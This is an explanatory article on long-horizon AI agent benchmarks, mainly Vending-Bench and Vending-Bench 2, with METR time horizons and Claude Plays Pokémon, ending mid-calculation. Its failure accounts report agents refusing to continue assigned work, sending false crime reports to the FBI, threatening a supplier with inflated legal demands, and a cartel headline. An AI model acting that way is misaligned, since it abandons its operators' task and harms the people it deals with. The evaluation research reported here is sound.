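# Vending machines and Pokémon as tests of AI agents: what long-horizon benchmarks measure

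## Why test AI agents on a vending machine or a Pokémon game?

Vending-Bench and Claude Plays Pokémon test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can keep working sensibly at a single task for a very long time. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, the system runs a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock by e-mail, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In Claude Plays Pokémon, which the AI company Anthropic began streaming publicly in early 2025, its model Claude plays *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s video game in which the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and uses them to fight other trainers. An independent developer soon set up a similar stream for Google's model Gemini, and Andon Labs has since released a longer Vending-Bench 2.

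These benchmarks test language models. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model produces only text, so it acts through a harness, which is software that describes the situation to the model, reads its reply and carries out any tool calls in it. A tool call is a request for an action, such as sending an e-mail or pressing a button in the game. The harness reports the result, the model chooses its next action, and the loop repeats. A language model in such a loop is called an agent, and one complete attempt at a test is called a run.

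A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at each step, called its context window, and long runs exceed that limit. In most experiments in the first *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, which was less than the models could have read. The agent could see older information only if it had saved it in a scratchpad or a database and looked it up again.

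A benchmark is a set of one or more fixed tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability its makers say it measures. The vending machine and Pokémon tests are meant to measure long-term coherence, which is the ability to keep pursuing a goal, with a correct picture of the situation, over hundreds or thousands of steps in which early choices limit later ones. The bank balance in the vending machine test is easy to read, but it is only indirect evidence of coherence, so using it that way requires an argument that the two are connected.

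### The argument for long, easy tasks

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, began by asking why language models had not taken over most remote work as "digital co-workers" by early 2025. By their account, the models had reached doctoral level in many academic subjects, and they beat most professional programmers at competitive coding and worked faster than people. Tests made of short questions were apparently missing something that jobs require.

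For a candidate, they turned to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that most training data had models do one step at a time. He said a model that ran into trouble "might just get stuck and get lost". He expected training on longer projects to help a great deal, and better models to recover from errors more effectively. But he was more cautious than the short version of his view suggests. Patel proposed that models were already very clever token by token and mainly lacked the ability to stay on course. Schulman replied that other deficits would turn up, perhaps in taste or in dealing with ambiguity, and that a little more coherence would not be enough for artificial general intelligence.

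The other observation came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had compared people and agents on the same problems under different time limits and found, as Backlund and Petersson report, that extra time helped the agents far less than the people. But those were hard problems from AI research, so an agent that gains nothing from a sixth hour may have lost track of what it was doing or may have run out of ideas.

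These tests therefore use a very long task whose individual steps a current model can manage. If an agent can write an order, read a delivery notice and set a price, but the business still collapses in the fourth month, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. Backlund and Petersson claim only that such a task measures coherence "in a more isolated manner". They are right to be cautious, because running a shop well also takes bargaining and a feel for prices. A perfectly coherent agent can still earn little, so a low profit is weaker evidence about coherence than a collapse is.

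The puzzle has changed since 2025 but hasn't gone away. Agents now do a good deal of real work, but they still succeed less often as tasks get longer. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November account of how its own researchers use agents, OpenAI estimated that agents succeed at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate was 35%, up from 13%. OpenAI still describes people as central to the research.

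METR found a similar pattern more recently when it measured budgets in money instead of time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had been competing since 2024. The two most successful models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, increased the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. METR estimated that human effort costs about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent. Depending on the model, a person became better value than the agent at budgets above $0 to $3,300. Agents were still better value for small jobs and worse for large ones, though METR calls its human figure very uncertain and newer models may do better.

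David Hershey, who leads Claude Plays Pokémon at Anthropic, had a more practical reason for wanting a long task: his job was to help customers build agents. As he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he wanted to see how Claude handles work over a very long period. He could have programmed a route through the game, but that would have tested only whether Claude follows instructions, and he already knew that it does. He was more interested in what Claude did after a wrong guess. Earlier models would act on a false assumption more or less indefinitely, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model then on the stream, would waste some hours on it and then try something else. Hershey began the project on the side and returned to it with each major new model, more to get to know the model than to rank it. He was unsure how long the game would remain useful as a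 benchmark, since a slightly better Claude might win.

### What games and simulated shops offer

A simulation is quicker than having an agent run a real shop for a year, and the evaluator can restart it under the same conditions. A run of the first Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time, and Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, starting with $500 each time. Repeated runs still take a lot of computation. A run of the successor, which simulates a year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and an average of 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, and the published scores are still averages over five runs.

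Software can score these tests without a judge by checking how much money is in the account or how far the player has got in the game. By contrast, two experts may never agree on whether a piece of research is good.

Games and shops also make an agent live with its earlier decisions. An agent that buys goods nobody wants has less cash for goods that would sell, and it may notice only weeks later. In one run of *Pokémon Red*, Claude wrongly concluded that it had already made it through a cave, Mt. Moon, and deleted all its notes on it. The deletion did no immediate harm, but Claude still had to get through the cave.

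Many other tests of agents lack features of real work that a vending business has. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its software tasks differ from real ones: they involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. A vending business has suppliers to bargain with and starts with very little cash. In Vending-Bench 2, if an agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten consecutive days, its run ends.

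Scoring by profit also has no defined upper limit, as Backlund and Petersson point out, whereas a test of a hundred questions stops being useful once every good model answers them all correctly. They would consider their vending machine benchmark exhausted when models consistently understand and use the rules of the simulation to reach a high net worth, with little variation between runs. Pokémon has an ending, and once models can reach it, a better model can only finish faster or with less help.

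### How small errors add up, and what recovery changes

If every step is easy, it is not obvious why three thousand of them should be hard. The usual explanation is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that at each step an agent has the same small chance *ε* of a mistake from which it cannot recover, regardless of what has happened before. Its chance of getting through *N* steps is then

(1 − *ε*)^*N*

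A short run of Vending-Bench 2 has about 3,000 messages. If an agent has a 0.1% chance (*ε*) of making a run-ending error at each of 3,000 steps, it would finish about 5% of its runs (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). An agent with an *ε* of 0.01% would finish about 74%. On a test of single steps, these two agents would score 99.9% and 99.99%, and an evaluator would need thousands of questions to tell them apart.

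The same formula also gives the length of task that an agent can finish at a given error rate. For an even chance of success, *N* is roughly 0.69/*ε*, or about 690 steps for the first agent and 6,900 for the second. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. Progress that is barely visible on short questions may therefore make a large difference over a simulated year.

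All this assumes that an agent can't recover from its mistakes, but it can recover from most of them. If an agent slips at 1% of its steps and repairs nine slips out of ten, its rate of lasting mistakes is 0.1%, and 5% of runs survive, as before. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the lasting rate drops to 0.01% and 74% survive. An evaluator who counted only slips would miss this difference, because the slip rate is 1% in both cases.

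Recovery can also be slow, and then "survival" is the wrong measure. Imagine an agent that goes off course once in every 1,000 steps on average and takes 100 steps on average to recover. Over 3,000 steps it will go off course about three times, and the simple formula would count 95% of its runs as failures. Yet it spends about 91% of its steps on useful work, and its shop may well make money. If recovery takes 10,000 steps instead, the first derailment effectively ends the run. These numbers are invented, but they show that two agents with the same error rate can get very different results over a year.

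Experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* support the doubts about the formula. They showed that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, treats independent compounding as a null model, a baseline for comparison rather than a confirmed law. The survey's alternative is that runs tend either to go fine or to fail catastrophically. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what makes a run switch from one to the other.

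How often agents recover from errors depends on the agent. *ReflectPO* (2026) gives figures for a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two tests of tool use over many turns. About 79% of the model's runs on one test and 96% on the other contained at least one error, and it later repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. A larger model would probably do better. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch a mistake in time, but it suggests that these failures were due less to bad luck late in a run than to agents neglecting available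 information for a long time.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Even the strongest models can still lose a lot of time after a setback. When Vals AI, which tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the building game Minecraft for 141 hours, the agent got further than any earlier system. Then an explosion destroyed its equipment, and it did almost nothing except farm potatoes for several hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

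### Steps, tokens and human hours

The arithmetic above measures length in steps, which makes sense because an agent can make a mistake at each one. But a run may be long only because the agent kept failing. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Tokens measure how much text the model processes, which matters for cost and for the strain on the context window. Most runs of the first Vending-Bench consumed around 25 million tokens, but much of such a total is likely to be repetition. For example, a harness that sends 30,000 tokens of history at every step uses 30 million in a thousand steps.

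Evaluators can also count the time that a skilled person would need for the task. This has little to do with how long the agent is busy and is closer to a measure of difficulty. The best-known example is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve for each agent that relates the probability of success to the human time *t*. In its simplest form the curve is

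*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours therefore does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

The horizon has grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces it from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit. In May, METR warned that values over 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities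 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, puts the horizon in that update at about one human work week for recent models including GPT-6 Astra, and says it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

This scale is weakest at its upper end. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*,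 objects that success half the time is a low bar. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, requires 80% success and replaces METR's tasks with tasks from inside AI companies. He estimates time horizons of about nine minutes for Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 for OpenAI. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

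A task can be long by one of these counts and short by another. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, however many tokens they use, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A programming task may take an expert a full day but an agent fairly few steps, because agents often write in one go what people build up piece by piece. Vending-Bench takes up to 2,000 messages and about 25 million tokens, while the one human tester spent five hours on it. So an agent with a time horizon of a work week may still be unable to keep a vending machine stocked for a simulated year. METR itself expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work.

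## How did the first Vending-Bench work, and what went wrong in it?

The scores from the first Vending-Bench are out of date because developers have replaced every model that Backlund and Petersson tested in February 2025. The design is still relevant because Vending-Bench 2 and several imitators kept most of it. The original paper is also useful because it includes long excerpts from runs that collapsed.

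### What the agent saw and could do

The agent began with $500 and owed $2 a day for its machine, which had twelve slots in four rows. Two rows held small items and two held large ones. A run lasted 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. Another tool skipped to the next morning, when the agent received a list of what had sold and a notice of any new e-mail. Because the limit applied to messages, not days, runs covered very different lengths of simulated time. One run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, covered about 18 days, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, reached day 222.

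The agent had three stores of unlimited size for anything that had dropped out of its 30,000-token window. The scratchpad held free text. The key-value store held facts under labels, such as a supplier's name, which the agent used to retrieve them. The vector database converted each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software searched it by computing the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding and each note's, so the agent could find a note without using its exact words.

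The main agent could send and read e-mails, search the web through the search engine Perplexity, and check its cash and its stock in storage. For physical work it had a sub-agent, which stood in for a person or robot at the site. The sub-agent moved goods from storage into the machine, collected the cash, set prices and counted what was left. The main agent gave it instructions in plain language and could ask it questions afterwards. The main agent's information about the machine therefore came mostly from reports.

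To get stock, the agent searched for popular products and for wholesalers near its address, then e-mailed the wholesalers. When a new day began, the software generated a reply for each address that belonged to a real wholesaler. Perplexity supplied facts about the company, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the reply in the company's name. An order had to include the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrived in storage a few days later, and the agent received an e-mail saying so. It then had to send the sub-agent to stock the machine.

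The score was net worth at the end of the run, counting cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price. Buying goods therefore didn't change the score, even if no one would ever buy them from the machine. Vending-Bench 2 dropped unsold goods from the score.

### How the simulation calculated sales

Backlund and Petersson describe their customers in words and publish no coefficients. In outline, the sales of one product on one day are

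sales = *B* × price factor × weekday × month × weather × variety + noise

The software rounds the result and keeps it between zero and the number of units in the machine. GPT-4o supplies three numbers for each product, which the software then stores. They are the base sales *B*, a reference price *r*, and the price elasticity *ε*, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The simplest price factor that fits the description, for a price *p*, is

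price factor = 1 − *ε* × (*p* − *r*)/*r*

The weekday, month and weather factors make sales higher on a sunny June weekend than on a rainy Monday in February. The variety factor raises sales for a good range of products and lowers them by at most half for an excessive one.

Here is one day with invented numbers. A can of cola has base sales of 8 and a reference price of $2.00, and the agent charges $2.20. For the elasticity, 2.5 is a reasonable guess: Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, a later simulation of 20 vending machines, chose values between 2.4 and 3.5. The price is 10% too high, so the price factor is 1 − 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.75. It is a Saturday (1.3) in June (1.1) with some rain (0.9), and the machine holds slightly too many products (0.9). Expected sales are

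8 × 0.75 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 6.95

If the noise that day is −0.7, the result is 6.25, and the machine sells 6 cans. If the slot holds only 4, the machine sells 4 and the other customers leave.

The agent sees none of these factors. Suppose it charged $2.00 on Friday, when the weekday factor was 1.0, and raised the price on Saturday, with all other factors unchanged. It could expect 7.13 sales on Friday and 6.95 on Saturday, and might conclude that customers hardly notice the higher price. But a Saturday at $2.00 would bring 9.27 sales, so the increase loses a quarter of them. At a wholesale cost of $0.90 a can, expected Saturday profit falls from $10.19 to $9.03. An agent can discover this only if it compares similar days over several weeks and keeps a record of the prices it tested.

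The weak point of this design is that a language model made up the customer demand. In a comparison of business simulations, Shi and colleagues mark the first Vending-Bench as neither open source nor grounded in real commercial data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a high score came from good management and how much from choosing products that GPT-4o happened to give high base sales. Real data would solve only part of the problem. Shi and colleagues calibrated their own simulator on six months of sales from 99 machines, but they still had to assume the elasticities.

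### The scores of February 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and had one person do the task once. The last two columns give the average day of the last sale and the average day on which the agent's 30,000-token window filled up.

| Agent | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Last sale (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
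| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

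Four of the nine models finished, on average, with less than the $500 they started with. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average stayed above $500 because of one good run, while its other four runs failed within days without a sale. GPT-4o mini made money in two of its five runs. It sold more goods than the person did but charged too little for them.

Sonnet's average also hides a split between three runs that gained money and two that did not. Given the mean and the minimum, the three successful runs must have averaged about $3,370, so few runs can have ended near the reported average of $2,218. In its best run, Sonnet tracked the remaining units and average daily sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier. But it also ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it had in storage. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash,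 and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

Five runs this uneven leave the true average very uncertain. Backlund and Petersson show the spread in charts, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. If Sonnet's two failures ended between $476 and $500 and the three successes were identical, the standard deviation would be about $1,580. Any differences among the successes would make it larger. The usual 95% interval for the mean would then run from about $260 to $4,180. This interval is only a guide, because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution and these runs clearly don't have one. It is wide enough to include both o3-mini's average and the human's result.

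The problem persists with stronger models. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built a vending simulation inspired by Vending-Bench and ran each model five times for a simulated year with faults, refunds and phishing e-mails. Claude Opus 4.6 finished every run and made $2,834 on average, with a 95% interval from $824 to $4,844.

### One person for five hours

The claim that Sonnet beat a human is based on one participant, who had no prior knowledge of the task. That person worked through a chat window for five hours with the same tools as the models. The session covered 67 simulated days and ended while the machine was still making sales. The models' runs were longer on average in the two most important cases, so comparing final totals favours the models.

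Dividing the gain by the number of days is fairer. Sonnet's last sale came on day 102 on average, 82.2% of the way through the run, which implies runs of about 124 days. The same calculation gives about 107 days for o3-mini. These lengths are approximate because they come from averages, not individual runs.

| Agent | Gain over $500 | Approximate days | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $1,718 | 124 | $13.8 |
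| Human | $344 | 67 | $5.1 |
| o3-mini | $407 | 107 | $3.8 |

Sonnet stays well ahead, but the human overtakes o3-mini. Even this comparison is probably unfair to the human, who spent the early days finding suppliers and learning what sold, and had fewer days left to profit from it.

Sonnet's advantage came from selling more items, roughly 12.6 a day against the human participant's 5.1. It made slightly less on each item, about $1.26 against $1.39 before the daily fee. The participant reported negotiating prices, trying a wide range of goods and looking up historical sales statistics, but never noticed that some weekdays were better than others.

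Backlund and Petersson argue that people would at least be more consistent than the models. The human participant, who had succeeded once, thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the task. That is plausible, but it is one person's opinion of their own reliability. Sonnet's failure rate is also very uncertain. It failed in two of five attempts, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 5% to 85%.

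A scripted program is a more repeatable baseline because researchers can run it as often as they like. Shi and colleagues included one that sets stock targets from recent demand and restocks weekly. Four of the five models they tested in 2026 earned less than the script. But a script can also be a weak baseline. In Cheng and colleagues' simulation, a fixed restocking routine lost an average of $257 over a year without incidents. The first Vending-Bench had no scripted baseline, so its results don't show how much of Sonnet's profit a simple script could have earned.

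### A late delivery and what followed

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. Each order confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine. But the goods could arrive later in the day, so the sub-agent found nothing in storage and reported an error. The agent then looked for some other explanation and acted on it, when it could have waited for the delivery e-mail or checked the storage again in the afternoon.

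In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly concluded that the system had failed. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and it soon wrote to an executive team to warn that the business was at risk of collapse. It had also misread the rules, thinking that the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business, but the simulation had no way to do this, so the $2 fee continued. The agent considered the charges theft and, at message 359, addressed a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. After that, it refused when the harness reminded it to continue, writing in one reply that "the business is dead". The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

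The agent listed its losses as $24 stolen and $476 "under attack". The second figure equals Sonnet's lowest final net worth, $500 less twelve daily fees. If this was the lowest-scoring run, the agent lost under 5% of its money in a complete breakdown, because few simulated days passed while it wrote complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged $373, over $100 less, partly because simulated days kept passing while it sold almost nothing. Among failed runs, net worth is therefore a poor measure of how badly the agent broke down.

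The worst run of o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery, and the agent then looked for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it stopped producing valid tool calls. For about 1,300 messages, until the run ended, it wrote that it was about to advance to the next day, but not in the format that the harness could execute. The harness replied each time with a general reminder to continue by using tools. The published excerpt shows no message explaining that the previous call had the wrong format. Such a message might have rescued the run, so the model may not be entirely at fault.

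Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite error, concluding that a delivery had not arrived when it had. It had checked the storage only once, before the goods came, and another check would have shown they were there. Instead, it accused the supplier of taking the money and sending nothing. It threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

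A few agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and then wrote hundreds of useless messages, some of which told a story about a despairing agent. Around message 1,081 it noticed that the delivery e-mail, which had been available for some time, was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again, succeeded and made some sales. Wang and colleagues found that teams of agents also neglected available evidence in failed runs.

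Other runs declined without a dramatic breakdown. All the models used far fewer tools per day after about day 120, and o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next morning. Tests with GPT-4o mini suggest that the threat of bankruptcy helped keep agents working. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, sales did not rise, because the agent got stuck waiting from one day to the next. With a fee of $5 a day, no run reached day 100. Cutting the starting balance to $100 reduced sales markedly. Raising it to $2,500 helped only a little, and results varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion.

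These accounts show how a failure can unfold but not how common each kind is. Backlund and Petersson picked the excerpts, and although they call the delivery mistake the usual cause, they give no count.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

An agent that sees only its last 30,000 tokens might fail because it forgets old messages once they drop out of the window, or because it has too much text to work with, since language models often use long inputs poorly. Backlund and Petersson say in their abstract that the breakdowns do not seem to stem from memory limits. Their evidence is an experiment with one model and a correlation across nine models.

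*Vending-Bench* tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, with five runs for each. The agents with longer windows did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting were the main problem. But the result also suggests that long inputs do some harm, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. The paper's discussion makes the more cautious claim that growing input length cannot be the sole cause of the failures.

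Five runs per window are weak evidence either way. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini succeeded in two runs out of five. If its true chance of success were 40% at every window size, two sets of five runs would still differ by two or more successes about one time in three, just by luck. The experiment would have to be several times larger to establish that a shorter memory helps, and it covered only a small model that has since been superseded.

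The last two columns of the first table above show the day sales stopped and the day the window became full. Across the nine model averages, the correlation between them is 0.167, on a scale where 1 means the two rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. Backlund and Petersson take this as evidence that length alone doesn't explain the decline. But with nine points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, which is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one.

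The correlation also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window only on day 111. Without it, the correlation for the other eight models rises from 0.167 to about 0.81. We have some reason to doubt this data point, because the model's mean and minimum are identical for both net worth and units sold, as if they came from a single run. But dropping a point after seeing its effect is bad practice, so the 0.81 is no more trustworthy than the 0.167. The correlation can't settle the question when removing one of nine points changes it this much.

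Even a firm correlation between the date an agent's context window fills and the date its sales stop would be hard to interpret. An agent that sends fewer messages per day covers more days with the same number of messages, so its window fills later and its sales also tend to stop later. The two dates could therefore be correlated even if neither affects the other.

The order of events is more informative. If performance fell only while the input was growing, sales should have stopped by about the time the window filled. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point and o3-mini for 34, which is good evidence against this simple version of the overload theory, but not against forgetting, which begins only when the window is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows filled, three of them within a week, as one would expect if forgetting played a part. Haiku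 is a clear exception, since it made its last sale on day 8 and didn't fill its window until day 32.

The excerpts give a better reason to doubt that forgetting started the trouble. The confirmation the agents misread was only a few days old when they acted on it, and they knew the date but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Forgetting could still explain why they failed to recover, since hundreds of later complaints would push the original order out of their context.

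Later research has confirmed that long inputs can by themselves make models perform worse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises experiments in which performance fell as inputs grew longer, even when the added text was only blank space. Another possible cause is what *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its own earlier mistakes. To test this, researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less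 affected. Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem.

Self-conditioning would explain several of the results in Vending-Bench. An agent whose last 30,000 tokens consist mainly of its own legal threats is likely to write another one. A shorter window would remove such text sooner, which might be why the 10,000-token agents did better. But the explanation doesn't fit every case. In the self-conditioning experiments, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, whereas in Vending-Bench o3-mini, also a reasoning model, repeated its useless sentence for 1,300 messages. The task in the self-conditioning experiments, adding up numbers, is also very different from running a shop.

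The extra memory tools did little to make up for the short context window. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never retrieved it, although Backlund and Petersson think the writing itself may have helped it reason. When they varied the window size, GPT-4o mini used its memory tools about equally often at every size, so the agent with the shortest window did not compensate by taking more notes. The human used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

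Cheng and colleagues' later simulation shows that a capable agent may need little history. At each decision, the model receives only its instructions, the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps. GLM 5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five simulated years this way and made $2,400 to $2,900 on average. These models are much stronger than those of early 2025, so the short history doesn't fully explain their results. But the harness also gave them up-to-date information about the business at every step, whereas the agents in the first Vending-Bench had to remember to check the storage again.

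## What do scores on the year-long Vending-Bench 2 show?

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. The agent still runs one machine, starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but each run now lasts a full simulated year, suppliers may try to cheat the agent, and the score is the final bank balance. These changes made the simulation more like a real business, but they also gave commercial skill more weight in a score that was already only indirect evidence of long-term coherence.

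### What the new rules test

Andon Labs now ends a run after a simulated year instead of after 2,000 messages. This makes coherence matter more, since an agent that breaks down in its third month loses most of a year's income. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day. An agent that only waited would run out of money after 250 days and lose its machine soon afterwards.

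Unsold goods no longer count towards the score, and the agent is told that only its final bank balance matters. Cash from customers stays in the machine until the agent has it collected. A good agent should therefore stop reordering in the last weeks, sell its remaining stock and have the cash collected before the year ends. This requires some planning and keeping accurate track of the date.

Hostile suppliers also test how well an agent judges prices. Some quote unreasonable prices, and some promise one thing and deliver another. Even the honest ones try to get as much as they can, so an agent that accepts the first offer overpays. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* relays Andon's account that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, trusted its suppliers too much and bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. An agent could overpay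 like this even if it remembered its plans perfectly and restocked on time.

Late deliveries confused agents in the first Vending-Bench. Vending-Bench 2 includes them deliberately, and a trusted supplier can also go out of business. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had closed. An agent needs reserve stock and a second supplier, and it has to change its plan when an order fails. Customers can also demand refunds at any time, which tests honesty as well as bookkeeping, because an agent can keep the money by refusing to pay.

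Better note-taking tools and a reminder system make the task easier in one respect, because an agent can set a reminder to check on an order instead of relying on a message that may have dropped out of its context window. Poor memory should therefore explain less of a low score than it did in the first version.

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by changing supplier. Steady tool use is a sign of coherence, while good prices are mostly a sign of commercial skill. The final balance combines the two, so one agent could reach $8,000 by buying well but working less from the autumn, and another by working steadily but overpaying.

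### The leaderboard in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the leaderboard listed 63 models, each averaged over five runs. A day later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models with six runs each. The table combines the leading scores from both. The last column shows the developer's price for the tokens in one run, where Andon gave it.

| Model | Mean final balance | ± | Runs | Cost per run |
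|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 5 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | 6 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 5 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 5 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | 6 | $476 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 5 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | 5 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | 5 | – |
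| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | 5 | – |

The leaderboard doesn't define its ± figures. They could be standard deviations, which describe how far single runs typically fall from the average, or standard errors, which describe how far that average is likely to be from the model's true average. With five runs, the standard deviation is √5 (about 2.2) times the standard error. Standard errors are more likely, because Andon Labs uses them for the error bars on *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test in which agents draw floor plans from photographs.

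For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the answer hardly matters. Their averages differ by $245. If the ± figures are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

√(2,094² + 1,181²) ≈ $2,404

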